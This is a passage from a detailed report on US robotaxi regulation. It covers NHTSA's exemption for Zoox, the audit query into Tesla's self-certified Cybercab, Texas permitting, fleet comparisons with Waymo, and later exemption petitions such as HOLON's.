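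Members of the public most likely paid from 4 September. EVwire's *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4* (2026) cited Tesla's own Robotaxi account for the start of public rides at 5 p.m. that day. Those riders booked through an app that already charged for the Model Y, and they could not choose which car came. It would have been odd to make only the Cybercab rides free, and Tesla would probably have advertised it. It is much less clear whether the invited guests paid the day before.

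Zoox charged for rides first, since nobody reports a paid Cybercab ride before September. Its lead was 25 days if Tesla's first fares date from 4 September, 24 days if Tesla charged its guests on 3 September, and longer if Stanciuc's report meant that early public rides were free.

Tesla's Model Y service began much earlier, in June 2025, and charged from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that each ride cost $4.20 in a small area of southern Austin, and that a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. On the first day, a screen at Tesla's command center showed 112 rides over 499 miles. By September 2026 the service had spread to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and some cars ran with no employee on board.

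Tesla therefore began charging for robotaxi rides almost 14 months before Zoox did. But the Model Y has manual controls and raises no question under the brake pedal rule, so those rides don't affect which company first charged for a ride in a car without manual controls.

### Why Tesla filed no petition

NHTSA has confirmed that Tesla did not petition for an exemption, according to Stan. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) attributes the decision to scale. Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs, but an exemption like Zoox's covers only 2,500 vehicles a year.

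However, the limit would not have held Tesla back at first. NHTSA estimated in September that the company had about 1,000 Cybercabs, which would have fit within a single year's allowance. Applying in 2026 would mainly have delayed Tesla, and an exemption would also have come with conditions. NHTSA forbade Zoox to sell its exempt vehicles to the public, and the same condition would have blocked Musk's plan to sell Cybercabs.

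Axios described Tesla's choice as a bet that its reading of the rules would survive scrutiny, or that Washington would change the rules before the disagreement mattered. A timely rule change is more plausible for Tesla than it was for Zoox in 2022, because NHTSA is now revising the relevant standards. In September 2026 NHTSA said it had begun work on eight rules, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and hoped to finish in the coming months.

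Tesla also thought it was on good terms with the agency. On an earnings call before the launch, its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said Tesla had been "open and honest" with NHTSA for years about its plans for the car. He described the agency as a partner, but did not go so far as to say that the two fully agreed. NHTSA opened its investigation on the day the service began, so what Tesla had told it beforehand had not persuaded it that the certificate was sound.

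### Tesla's argument, standard by standard

Tesla has not published its legal reasoning. Outsiders can reconstruct only the outline, from press accounts and from the questions NHTSA has asked.

A manufacturer has to certify that a car meets every applicable standard, and Tesla's case seems to depend on the word "applicable". According to Gear Live (2026), Tesla holds that the pedal requirement does not cover a car built without a pedal. Taken literally, this argument is too broad, because it would let a manufacturer avoid any equipment rule by leaving out the equipment. For example, a car without headlamps would not need to meet the headlamp standard.

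A better defense for Tesla, close to the one Zoox made in 2022 and later gave up, is that rules meant to help a human driver don't apply to a car without one. NHTSA seems to expect this argument. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that the agency asked Tesla which standards it thinks do not apply to a car that handles the whole driving task.

The argument is stronger for some standards than for others. The table shows how Tesla could apply it to three requirements NHTSA has asked about.

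| Standard | Requirement | Argument open to Tesla | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 108, lamps | A turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel rotates | No wheel can rotate, and the computer can cancel the signal after a turn | NHTSA treated the same gap in Zoox's car as one that needed an exemption |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors | Mirrors serve a driver, and the Cybercab has none | NHTSA told Zoox that mirrors remain compulsory in cars that no human drives |
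| No. 135, brakes | A foot control for the service brakes | A foot control serves a driver, and the computer works the brakes | NHTSA decided in 2016 that it could not interpret this requirement away |

The brake standard is the hardest of the three for Tesla. Its foot-control requirement specifies how the brakes must work, without mentioning a driver, and the Cybercab's brakes work differently. For the turn signal, Tesla can at least argue that the rule describes an event that never happens in its car.

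Crash protection should be less of a problem for Tesla than it might have been for Zoox. The Cybercab's bench faces a dashboard, so it appears to fall within NHTSA's 2022 rule on front seats without controls. The rule does not cover Zoox's benches, which face each other.

Tesla can also cite NHTSA's plans to rewrite the standards, although they can be used against it too. If the pedal rule already exempted driverless cars, the agency would hardly need to propose an exception for them. But agencies sometimes amend a rule to clarify its existing meaning, as NHTSA promised to do after it accepted the hybrid car in 1999. Tesla could ask for the same treatment, but this time the agency seems to disagree with the company's reading of the rule.

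### The question of temporary controls

In its public filing on the Cybercab, NHTSA wrote that the car lacks "permanently attached" manual controls. A week later, the agency asked Tesla whether a human could drive the car with temporarily attached controls, which helps explain the wording. It also asked whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify the car and, if so, for which standards, according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). The agency has not said that Tesla did this.

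A manufacturer might have an innocent reason to fit temporary controls, such as attaching a steering wheel just to run the official stability control test. The test would still measure how the car behaves, and the result would hold after engineers removed the wheel.

A temporary brake pedal would be harder to defend, because the standard requires the pedal itself. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how removing any such equipment complies with a federal ban on making required safety equipment inoperative. Tesla cannot remove a required pedal before passengers get in, and fitting one that wasn't required would have achieved nothing for certification.

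Temporary controls could cause another problem later, because NHTSA proposes to drop the pedal requirement only for vehicles "designed never to be operated by a human". If an employee can plug in a wheel and pedals and drive a Cybercab away, Tesla may have to explain why the car fits that description. But such controls would give Tesla a practical advantage over Zoox, which presumably has to tow broken-down robotaxis.

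### The audit query and Tesla's secret answer

NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 on 3 September 2026. This does not mean that it has found a violation. In the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency said it would examine the process and technical data behind the Cybercab's certification, and how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. The agency's estimate of 1,000 vehicles is far above the 45 Cybercabs in Tesla's authorized Texas fleet, and presumably includes cars that Tesla had built but not yet put into service.

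NHTSA investigates a new model only when it suspects that the model's certificate may break federal rules, as Condon (2026) explained in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that NHTSA supported automated vehicles but had to make sure companies followed "all of our laws". The agency added that the existing standards remain in force until the new rules are ready.

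On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath by the end of the month. An incomplete or untruthful answer could cost it up to $139 million, according to Lambert. Besides evidence in Tesla's favor, the agency demanded any information suggesting that the car fails a standard, including results from tests that Tesla considered invalid. That request could matter a lot because it prevents Tesla from choosing which results NHTSA sees.

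On the brakes, NHTSA quoted the foot control requirement and reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance without a foot-operated brake. It then asked Tesla to explain in detail how the Cybercab complies. The reminder strongly suggests that NHTSA thinks the Cybercab does not comply, though it has not made a formal finding.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got 30 days, which moved the deadline to 30 October. Tesla then replied, but its public filing consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported the filing on 6 November.

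Some secrecy is normal in such cases because test data can reveal how a company engineers its cars. NHTSA blacked out much of Zoox's reply in 2022, but the public could still read Zoox's general legal argument. Tesla's reading of a published regulation is not obviously a trade secret, and other manufacturers would benefit from knowing whether NHTSA accepts it. The agency may still release a redacted version.

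The cars have stayed on the road during the inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported on 23 October that NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation. By early December there was still no public sign of a finding or of a petition from Tesla.

Tesla has kept to its plans. On its earnings call of 21 October, Moravy said the company aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, but gave no number or price. Musk said Tesla would keep most of the cars for its own service. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, gave November as the target for service in Dallas. He was probably referring to the Cybercab, since Tesla's app already offered rides there.

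Selling the cars would make an NHTSA ruling against Tesla harder to deal with. Tesla can withdraw its own fleet in an afternoon, but it would have to notify private owners and offer them a remedy. Some of those owners would have bought the car to earn income from it.

### Whether the Zoox decision helped Tesla

Some people in the industry thought the July decision on Zoox had made Tesla's position more secure. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* pointed to a passage in which NHTSA said that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system (ADS). The agency also said it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety from the ADS when deciding on an exemption.

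Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise who now co-leads the research firm AUTNMY AI, saw this as good news for Tesla. "ADS performance is not a central consideration of meeting the standards," Grant told Axios. Critics have long attacked Tesla's reliance on cameras, but in Grant's view, NHTSA has now said on the record that such criticism does not affect certification.

Grant is right about the law, but the passage added little to it. NHTSA had no standard for driving software before the Zoox decision either, so the main obstacle to a certificate was always the missing pedal and mirrors, not the quality of Tesla's software. Insurance Journal noted in May 2025 that the lack of such a standard limited the agency's powers over Tesla's planned taxis, but that the vehicles would still have to pass the older safety checks.

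The Zoox decision weakens Tesla's reading that the foot control and mirror rules do not apply. NHTSA took eleven months to exempt Zoox from both rules, and Zoox would not have needed those exemptions if Tesla's reading were correct.

Tesla could reply that an exemption does not formally decide what a standard means, and that a company may ask for one simply to end an argument. Zoox did roughly that in June 2025, and NHTSA then closed its investigation without ruling on the certificate. Tesla can therefore truthfully say that the agency has never made a final finding against a passenger car on this point.

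This reply probably does more to reduce Tesla's blame than to show that it complied with the law. The Safety Act bans a company from issuing a certificate it has reason to know is false, and Tesla could cite the unresolved Zoox case as evidence of an honest disagreement about the law. But by September 2026 Tesla also knew about the 2016 letter to Google, the dispute with Zoox and the exemption that ended it, so it would struggle to claim that NHTSA's view was a surprise.

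NHTSA's decision on Zoox may also help Tesla. The agency concluded that a car without a pedal or mirrors can be at least as safe overall as one that has them. That conclusion rests on evidence about Zoox's vehicle and does not automatically apply to the Cybercab, but it makes it harder to argue that a missing pedal is dangerous in itself, and so harder to justify a severe penalty.

### What NHTSA could do

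If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab does not comply, it can order a recall and seek civil penalties under the Safety Act. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer repairs the car, replaces it or refunds the buyer. Zoox has handled its software recalls by installing new code, but Tesla could not add a brake pedal that way. It would have to redesign the Cybercab or stop using the cars until it had another legal basis for operating them.

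Tesla could also ask NHTSA to treat the violation as inconsequential to safety, which would spare it the recall. The Zoox decision would be useful evidence for such a request. But manufacturers normally use this procedure for small mistakes such as a misprinted label, so it would be poorly suited to equipment that Tesla left out on purpose and intends to keep leaving out.

A settlement like Zoox's seems more likely. Tesla could apply for a Part 555 exemption, and since 31 July 2026 NHTSA has been able to extend one to cars a company has already built. The existing Cybercabs would fit within the annual cap. But Tesla would have to accept that cap and the exemption's conditions, and it would need permission to charge fares in the meantime. When Zoox settled in 2025, its temporary permit did not allow fares.

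Tesla's best hope is that NHTSA finishes the new brake rule before its investigation ends. The investigation of Zoox lasted 29 months. If this one took as long, it would end in February 2029, well after NHTSA expects to have finished revising the standards. A new rule would not normally make an old certificate valid, because a car has to meet the standards in force when its manufacturer built it. But NHTSA would have little reason to punish Tesla heavily for omitting a part it no longer required in new cars. NHTSA would also have to finish the other revisions in time, since changing the brake standard would not resolve the questions about mirrors and turn signals.

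### What Texas requires

Texas made the Austin launch easier than it would have been in California. Since 2017 the state has let cars drive on public roads with no human on board if they meet a few conditions. The owner must register, title and insure the car. The car must have a recording device and be able to obey traffic law, and its automated driving system must comply with applicable federal law and safety standards. Cities cannot add their own rules.

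Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law, requires companies that carry passengers or goods commercially without a driver to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. A company must certify that its vehicles meet the state's conditions and can bring themselves to a safe stop if the ADS fails. It must also give the state a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicles. The department can suspend or restrict the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. A company that sells rides through an app generally needs a separate ride-hailing permit.

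Tesla had authorization for 314 driverless vehicles in Texas at the time of the launch, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Engadget, which cited The New York Times. It was unclear how many of the 45 were carrying passengers and how many were still test cars.

The state relies heavily on what the company certifies, much as the federal system does. California, by contrast, kept Zoox from charging for rides even after the company received its federal exemption.

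The federal dispute still matters in Texas because the state's conditions refer to federal standards. If NHTSA found that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla's state authorization could also be at risk. Texas would then have to decide whether to act at once or wait for Tesla and NHTSA to settle, as California did when inspectors found apparent violations in Zoox's cars.

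## What being first is worth in the robotaxi market

On 31 July 2026, the day Zoox's exemption took effect, the libertarian magazine Reason published an article by Tosin Akintola headlined *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race*. Zoox had about 100 cars and had never charged a fare, while Waymo had thousands of cars and was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Zoox was the front-runner only if federal permission mattered more than the size of the business.

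### The worry about incumbency

Akintola complained that NHTSA might end up favoring one company, but did not object to letting Zoox charge. As the only holder of a commercial exemption, Zoox would have "all the advantages of incumbency", which could lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. NHTSA had also said its oversight would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances", which Akintola called hardly a neutral way to write rules for a whole industry.

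Nuro's 2020 exemption was for delivery vehicles, so Zoox is the only company with one to carry passengers.

The article does not explain how capture would come about, but the most likely route is through data. NHTSA wants to use the reports Zoox must file to help it write the first performance standards for automated driving. If those standards measured what Zoox already records, in the way Zoox records it, Zoox could comply at almost no cost, while a company with different sensors or software might have to change its system. This could happen without anyone at NHTSA intending it, if the agency's staff knew Zoox's car much better than the others.

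NHTSA told Reason that its new standards will be "technology neutral" and that developers will be able to certify their own vehicles. Outsiders can't check this promise until the agency publishes a draft. If NHTSA keeps the promise, other companies will be able to leave out manual controls without an exemption, and Zoox's exemption will lose most of its value.

The exemption's conditions are a better reason to doubt that NHTSA wanted to favor Zoox over Waymo. They bind only Zoox, and NHTSA can tighten or relax them as its oversight evolves.

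Other companies can apply for exemptions, and NHTSA published simpler instructions for them along with the Zoox decision. Akintola's worry would be more serious if Zoox were still the only exempt passenger service when NHTSA drafts its performance standards.

### The three companies in figures

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla publish different information, so any comparison has to combine company statements with press reports and official records. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at 4,000. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put its paid rides at more than half a million a week, in 15 cities. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in late October that Waymo's cars had passed 300 million autonomous miles.

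The Zoox fleet figure comes from Transport Topics. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* cited Texas records showing 420 autonomous Tesla vehicles, 45 of them Cybercabs. Other reports from the same week gave a lower figure of 314 authorized vehicles.

All dates in the table are in 2026 unless it gives another year.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 (October) | 105 (July) | 420 in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs (September) |
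| Paid rides a week | More than 500,000 (October) | No published figure | No published figure |
| Cities with paid rides | 15 (October) | 1 (November) | 6, with the Cybercab only in Austin (September) |
| Miles without a human driver | More than 300 million (October) | 3 million (August) | 1 million (September) |
| Production or fleet growth | **Target:** a fleet of 20,000 by the end of 2027 | **Target:** 10,000 cars a year, with no date; the exemption allows 2,500 a year | **Target:** millions of Cybercabs, with no date; about 1,000 built by September, on NHTSA's estimate |

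Waymo had about 38 times as many cars as Zoox and had driven about 100 times as far. Waymo's cars drive another 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, they cover Zoox's lifetime mileage in less than six days.

Waymo also has enough cars to operate in several metropolitan areas at once. Bloomberg estimated that, as of 1 September, it had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver (relayed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Zoox's whole fleet was about the size of one of Waymo's smaller local operations.

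The targets in the last row are less reliable than the rest of the table. Funk reported that Amazon hopes to produce 10,000 cars a year eventually, but Zoox has built nothing close to that. Waymo's 20,000 comes from unnamed people familiar with its plans. The same people said that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, but its recalls in late November covered only 4,488, so it will probably miss that goal by a wide margin. But Waymo has carmakers to supply it, and Stumpf noted that Hyundai planned to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for it.

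### How many rides the exempt fleet could provide

Zoox does not publish its weekly rides, but Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what a robotaxi can do. Half a million rides a week from 4,000 cars is about 18 rides per car per day:

500,000 ÷ 7 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 18

Applying this to Zoox takes four assumptions:

- A Zoox robotaxi gives as many rides a day as a Waymo car.
- Every car is in service every day, with none set aside for testing or repairs.
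- Every ride is a paid one, although Zoox can charge only in Las Vegas.
- For the larger fleet, Zoox builds all 5,000 cars that the exemption allows over two years, and finds enough passengers for them.

With 105 cars each providing 18 rides a day, Zoox would provide 13,230 rides a week, or 2.6% of Waymo's half a million. With 5,000 cars it would provide 630,000, about a quarter more than Waymo was selling in October 2026.

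The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Zoox said that more than half a million people had ridden in its cars by 30 July, roughly 46 weeks after it opened to the public in Las Vegas. That is about 11,000 people a week. If the average ride carried 1.5 people and Zoox had 105 cars throughout, each car gave about 10 rides a day. The real number was probably somewhat higher, because the fleet was smaller for much of that time.

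Waymo's California service has a higher rate of rides per car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day there in September. Bloomberg counted at least 2,100 Waymo cars around San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car gave at most about 24 rides a day on average.

| Rides per car per day | Weekly rides with 105 cars | Weekly rides with 5,000 cars |
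|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,350 | 350,000 |
| 18 | 13,230 | 630,000 |
| 24 | 17,640 | 840,000 |

At any of these rates, Zoox's current fleet is tiny beside Waymo's, but the exemption's limit on growth is high enough for Zoox to approach or exceed Waymo's October volume by mid-2028. Production and demand are likely to keep it from reaching that volume.

To build 2,500 cars a year, Zoox would have to finish about 48 a week. It seems to have added only about 40 in almost a year, since NHTSA's investigation covered 64 Zoox cars in August 2025 and the recall of July 2026 covered 105. Zoox had little reason to build faster while it could not charge for rides, and its factory is meant for much larger numbers.

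Demand may be the harder problem. If Zoox could charge only in Las Vegas, it would have to sell 630,000 rides a week there to keep all 5,000 cars busy, far more than the 357,000 that Waymo sold in all of California in September. Some of the cars would sit idle or drive around empty, so Zoox can't use its full allowance without permission to charge in several more cities.

Waymo is also growing. If it reached 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and kept them as busy, it would sell about 2.5 million rides a week, four times as many as Zoox's 5,000 cars could provide.

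### What Zoox gains

The fares are worth little for now. At an assumed $20 a ride, 13,230 rides a week would bring in about $265,000, or just under $14 million a year. This estimate is too high because some of the cars were giving free rides in San Francisco. Amazon paid $1.2 billion for Zoox, according to Funk, and has been paying to run it since.

Even a robotaxi fleet much larger than Zoox's might not make money. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The loss was $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other businesses, but its revenue comes mainly from robotaxi rides and internet services. Zoox is unlikely to make a profit with 105 cars if Waymo is losing money with 4,000.

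Zoox probably gains more from learning what people will pay. A line for free rides on the Strip shows that visitors are curious, but not whether they would choose a Zoox over a cheaper Uber. Zoox can learn that only by charging fares, which it could not do until August 2026. The results may not apply everywhere, because a tourist might pay extra once for an unusual car, while a commuter in San Francisco compares prices every morning. Waymo has been collecting this kind of information since 2020, in more cities.

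Zoox is also gaining experience that Waymo doesn't have, as the first company to run a passenger service under an Operational Authorization. When Zoox asks to drive in a new city or in worse weather, it will learn what evidence the agency accepts. That should make later requests quicker and would help with a renewal in 2028. But this experience is an advantage only while companies need exemptions, and Waymo doesn't need it as long as its cars have steering wheels.

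Tesla's legal position could make Zoox's exemption more valuable. Zoox ran the only paid service without manual controls for less than four weeks before the Cybercab joined it, but NHTSA is still examining whether Tesla certified the car lawfully. If the agency forced the Cybercab off the road, Zoox would again have the only such service in the US, and its nearest competitor would face a legal barrier. That advantage would come from having asked for permission, regardless of the order in which the companies launched.

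Amazon was already funding Zoox before the exemption, but a large factory was a doubtful investment while the company could not charge for rides. Amazon now has a better reason to keep funding it. Waymo has a wider range of funders. It raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong reported that Waymo was relying more on outside investors and lenders while Alphabet's shareholders were unhappy about how much the parent company was spending. Zoox has no comparable outside funding on record, so it depends more on Amazon's continued support.

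### What the exemption leaves to the states and the market

California matters more to a robotaxi company than any other state. Hubbard found 357,000 weekly rides there, and Waymo's national total is about half a million, which suggests that California accounts for roughly 70% of Waymo's business. Zoox has a federal exemption but still can't charge passengers in California because it lacks the state permits. Since Zoox is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and already has cars on the city's streets, the missing permits probably limit its business more than the exemption's cap on fleet size does.

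Zoox also plans to expand to Austin and Miami, according to Reason, but Waymo and Tesla already offer rides in both cities. The exemption gives Zoox no special right to either market.

The gap in service area is widening too. Zoox spent the autumn adding the Las Vegas airport and the downtown districts to its service on the Strip. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Waymo's expansion was taking place within a single week, in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. A larger area makes each car more useful because passengers can only book trips that start and end inside it. A Las Vegas resident who lives outside the resort districts has little reason to use Zoox.

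Zoox may not have Las Vegas to itself for long. InsideEVs has reported that Waymo is bringing driverless rides there too. Zoox would then have to compete with a company that has far more cars, in the only city where it earns money. A group on the way to a show might well prefer Zoox's cabin, where passengers sit face to face. Direct competition would be a much better test of whether the design is worth paying for than the past year of free rides.

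### Where analysts disagree

Akintola is unusual among industry observers in treating Zoox as the front-runner. Funk described both Zoox and Tesla as working to catch up with Waymo. Leon Poultney, who covered the Cybercab launch for TechRadar, was not convinced that Tesla's driverless cars would catch Waymo, despite the million miles that Tesla advertised.

Akintola was writing about influence in Washington and the others were writing about size, so their judgments conflict less than they seem to. A small company can have a lot of influence over a rule if it is the only company the rule affects. But most of the rules NHTSA is preparing will also affect Waymo and Tesla, and both have the money to argue their case.

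Stumpf thought the gap between Waymo and everyone else could widen further if Waymo reached 20,000 cars, but Hubbard's figures give some reason to doubt that rides will grow in proportion to the fleet. Waymo had its busiest month yet in California in September, but its weekly rides were only about 8% above their April peak. Rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, while the cars drove 18% more miles. Nearly 48% of third-quarter miles had no passenger on board, up from about 41%.

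Hubbard's possible explanations were that Waymo had added cars faster than passengers, was sending empty cars to prepare new areas, or had cars in the wrong places because it had stopped using freeways for more than two months. The data don't show how much each contributed. The cause matters to Zoox because a shortage of passengers would be a warning to every company that plans to build thousands of robotaxis, while a freeway problem would mostly affect Waymo.

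Empty driving adds the cost of remote help to that of electricity and wear. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars about five times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so total help rose with mileage even though rides fell. Zoox also relies on remote staff, so it would face the same problem if it spread a larger fleet over a whole city.

Waymo has been off the freeways again since November, so its rides may dip a second time, but the size of Zoox's fleet would limit how much it could gain. During the summer pause, Waymo's weekly rides in California fell by about 27,000 from June to the July–August average, roughly twice as many as Zoox's entire fleet could provide at 18 rides per car per day.

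## What other manufacturers can expect after the Zoox decision

Two companies sought commercial exemptions for automated vehicles well before Zoox did. Nuro, a startup that built small delivery vehicles, received one in 2020. General Motors (GM) requested one for the Cruise Origin, a passenger shuttle, but never got a decision.

### Nuro and the Cruise Origin

Nuro had the easier case because its vehicle carried goods instead of people and belonged to the federal class of low-speed vehicles, which can go no faster than 25 mph. These vehicles have to meet only a short list of equipment rules, FMVSS No. 500, which does not require a brake pedal. Nuro mainly wanted to leave out the mirrors and the windshield.

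Nuro also faced an easier legal test than Zoox. According to NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption for an Electric Vehicle* (2019), Nuro applied on the ground for low-emission vehicles. That ground allows some loss of safety, as long as it is not unreasonable, whereas the ground Zoox used does not.

NHTSA asked for comments on Nuro's petition in March 2019 and published the grant on 11 February 2020. The grant covered 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Nuro had to report on how the vehicles performed and inform the communities where it planned to use them.

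The first of GM's two attempts, a January 2018 petition for an electric car without a steering wheel, stalled because NHTSA had to declare a petition complete before publishing it. NHTSA abolished that step in December 2018 to speed up later cases, and in March 2019 it asked for comments on GM's petition in a notice titled *General Motors, LLC*. GM dropped the petition in 2020, before NHTSA ruled on it, because it had decided to build the Origin instead.

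GM applied for an exemption for the Origin in February 2022. The shuttle had no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and its passengers faced each other, so the petition raised many of the same questions as Zoox's later one. NHTSA had not decided by October 2023, when one of Cruise's adapted cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In July 2024 GM shelved the Origin, citing regulatory uncertainty about its design and the lower cost of using a Chevrolet Bolt. That December it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

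It is hard to say how much the slow review contributed to this. NHTSA had held the petition for 20 months when the crash happened, almost twice as long as it later took to review Zoox's. But an exemption would not have prevented the crash or saved Cruise's permits in California.

Zoox had two advantages over GM. Its demonstration permit let it carry the public in the same model while NHTSA considered the commercial petition, and its owner kept funding the company.

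The two earlier petitioners, GM and Nuro, both turned to cars with steering wheels. GM planned to use the Bolt until it gave up on robotaxis. Nuro stopped building its own vehicles and now supplies its driving system to other companies for use in cars such as the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV.

### Who is waiting for a decision

The German company HOLON wants to sell an automated electric bus in the United States. On 28 August 2024 it applied for an exemption from parts of seven standards, on the same ground that Zoox later used. NHTSA's *HOLON U.S. Inc.--Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2024) describes a bus with nine seats and standing room for six. The bus has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but in an emergency a trained operator can drive it manually at about 4 mph, which should make it easier to move than a Zoox robotaxi if it gets stranded.

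The comment period on HOLON's application ended in January 2025, and NHTSA reopened it for another 30 days that September, in *HOLON--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025). NHTSA does not seem to have made a decision by early December 2026, more than 27 months after HOLON applied.

Zoox applied almost a year after HOLON but got a decision first. HOLON had not begun regular production when it applied, and its petition showed the bus in digital renderings. Zoox already had cars on the road, so it could probably offer much better evidence.

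Robomart, a delivery startup, has asked for relief from several requirements of No. 500, the low-speed standard that also applied to Nuro. In July 2026 NHTSA was still doing its initial review and had not asked for comments. It is unclear how far the application has moved since then.

The Zoox decision had not led to a rush of applications by the end of 2026. Neither Tesla nor Waymo is known to have applied, and no other company seems to have announced a petition for a passenger car without manual controls.

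### What an applicant can borrow from Zoox

NHTSA published 14 pages on the Zoox grant in the Federal Register. A later applicant can see which arguments the agency accepted and build its own case the same way, one standard at a time.

HOLON could use several of them. It also wants relief from the standards on wipers, lamps and rear visibility, for reasons similar to Zoox's. It says that its sensors cover every direction and have a cleaning system that does the work of wipers, and that a computer can operate the lamps without switches. NHTSA would need a good reason to reject these arguments for a bus after accepting very similar ones for a car.

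Other arguments would be harder to reuse. Zoox and HOLON both asked for relief from No. 208, on crash protection, but Zoox's request concerned only where to put a warning label, while HOLON's concerns seat belts. For a bus of its weight, the standard specifies protection for the driver's seat and, under one option, belts in the front row as well. HOLON's bus has no driver's seat, and its seats face in three directions. The company proposes to treat the forward-facing seats as the front row. NHTSA has to decide whether that protects passengers well enough, and the Zoox decision does not help answer that question.

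An applicant also cannot copy Zoox's evidence, because NHTSA let Zoox keep parts of its petition and appendices confidential, and test results for one car would not prove that another is safe. HOLON developed its driving system with another company, Mobileye, and NHTSA's guidance asks such applicants to explain in detail how they can vouch for the safety and competence of a system that someone else developed. Zoox did not have to explain this because it wrote its own software.

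The conditions on Zoox's exemption, such as remote staff in the United States and monthly reports, give other companies a fair idea of what to plan for. However, NHTSA says it will set terms case by case and discuss them with the applicant before granting an exemption. For example, a delivery vehicle with no passengers would have little need for a rule about unaccompanied children.

MEMA, the suppliers' association, asked NHTSA to treat recurring exemption requests as a sign that a standard needs revision. The wiper, lamp and mirror rules meet that description, since Zoox and HOLON have both asked for relief from them.

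### How much faster the next petition could be

Of the 201 days that NHTSA spent on Zoox's petition before asking for comments, it needed only 34 to publish its first notice. Under the new guidance, the agency can ask for comments in its first notice if the application is complete. With the other steps unchanged, the time would be:

34 days to publish + 30 days of comments + 111 days to decide = 175 days

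That is a little under six months, about half the time Zoox needed. The figure is optimistic because NHTSA warns that it may have follow-up questions even if an applicant sends everything on its list.

The list is long. Besides the comparison with each standard, NHTSA suggests that a company with an automated vehicle submit, among other things:

- the roads, speeds and weather in which the vehicle will operate at first, and how the company plans to extend them
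- the miles its system has driven, with all incidents that caused deaths or injuries
- the hardest braking the system can apply, and its shortest stopping distance from top speed
- how firefighters and police can move the vehicle
- the number of vehicles for each remote assistant on duty

Most of this is optional, but leaving it out could cost an applicant months of questions.

Some of the other changes are small, such as letting applicants file by email and no longer requiring three copies. A more important change lets a company ask for its exemption to start later. Otherwise, a company whose factory is not ready would waste part of its two years.

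The rule that lets exemptions cover vehicles already built is still interim. NHTSA took comments on it until 30 September 2026 and has promised a final version that responds to them. A company that builds cars before receiving an exemption therefore risks both a change to the rule and the denial of its petition.

NHTSA also expected its 2018 reform to speed up petitions, but GM's petition for the Origin was never granted. This time the agency can use Operational Authorizations to postpone decisions about wider use, and Robomart's application should be an early test of whether that helps.

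In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which companies would report data and bring in independent assessors in return for possible exemptions. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because few companies seemed likely to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies that want a commercial exemption now have to use Part 555, where NHTSA can impose much of the same reporting as a condition.

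### Changes that could make exemptions unnecessary

NHTSA is also rewriting the standards, and says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. The table shows the status of each change. None appears to have become final by early December 2026.

| Standard | Change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, transmission | No display of the selected gear | Proposed in March 2026 |
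| Nos. 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | No defroster, wipers or washer | Proposed in March 2026; comments closed on 15 April |
| No. 110, tires | Tire information goes on the left side of the vehicle, or another approved place, instead of the "driver's side" | Proposed in April 2026 |
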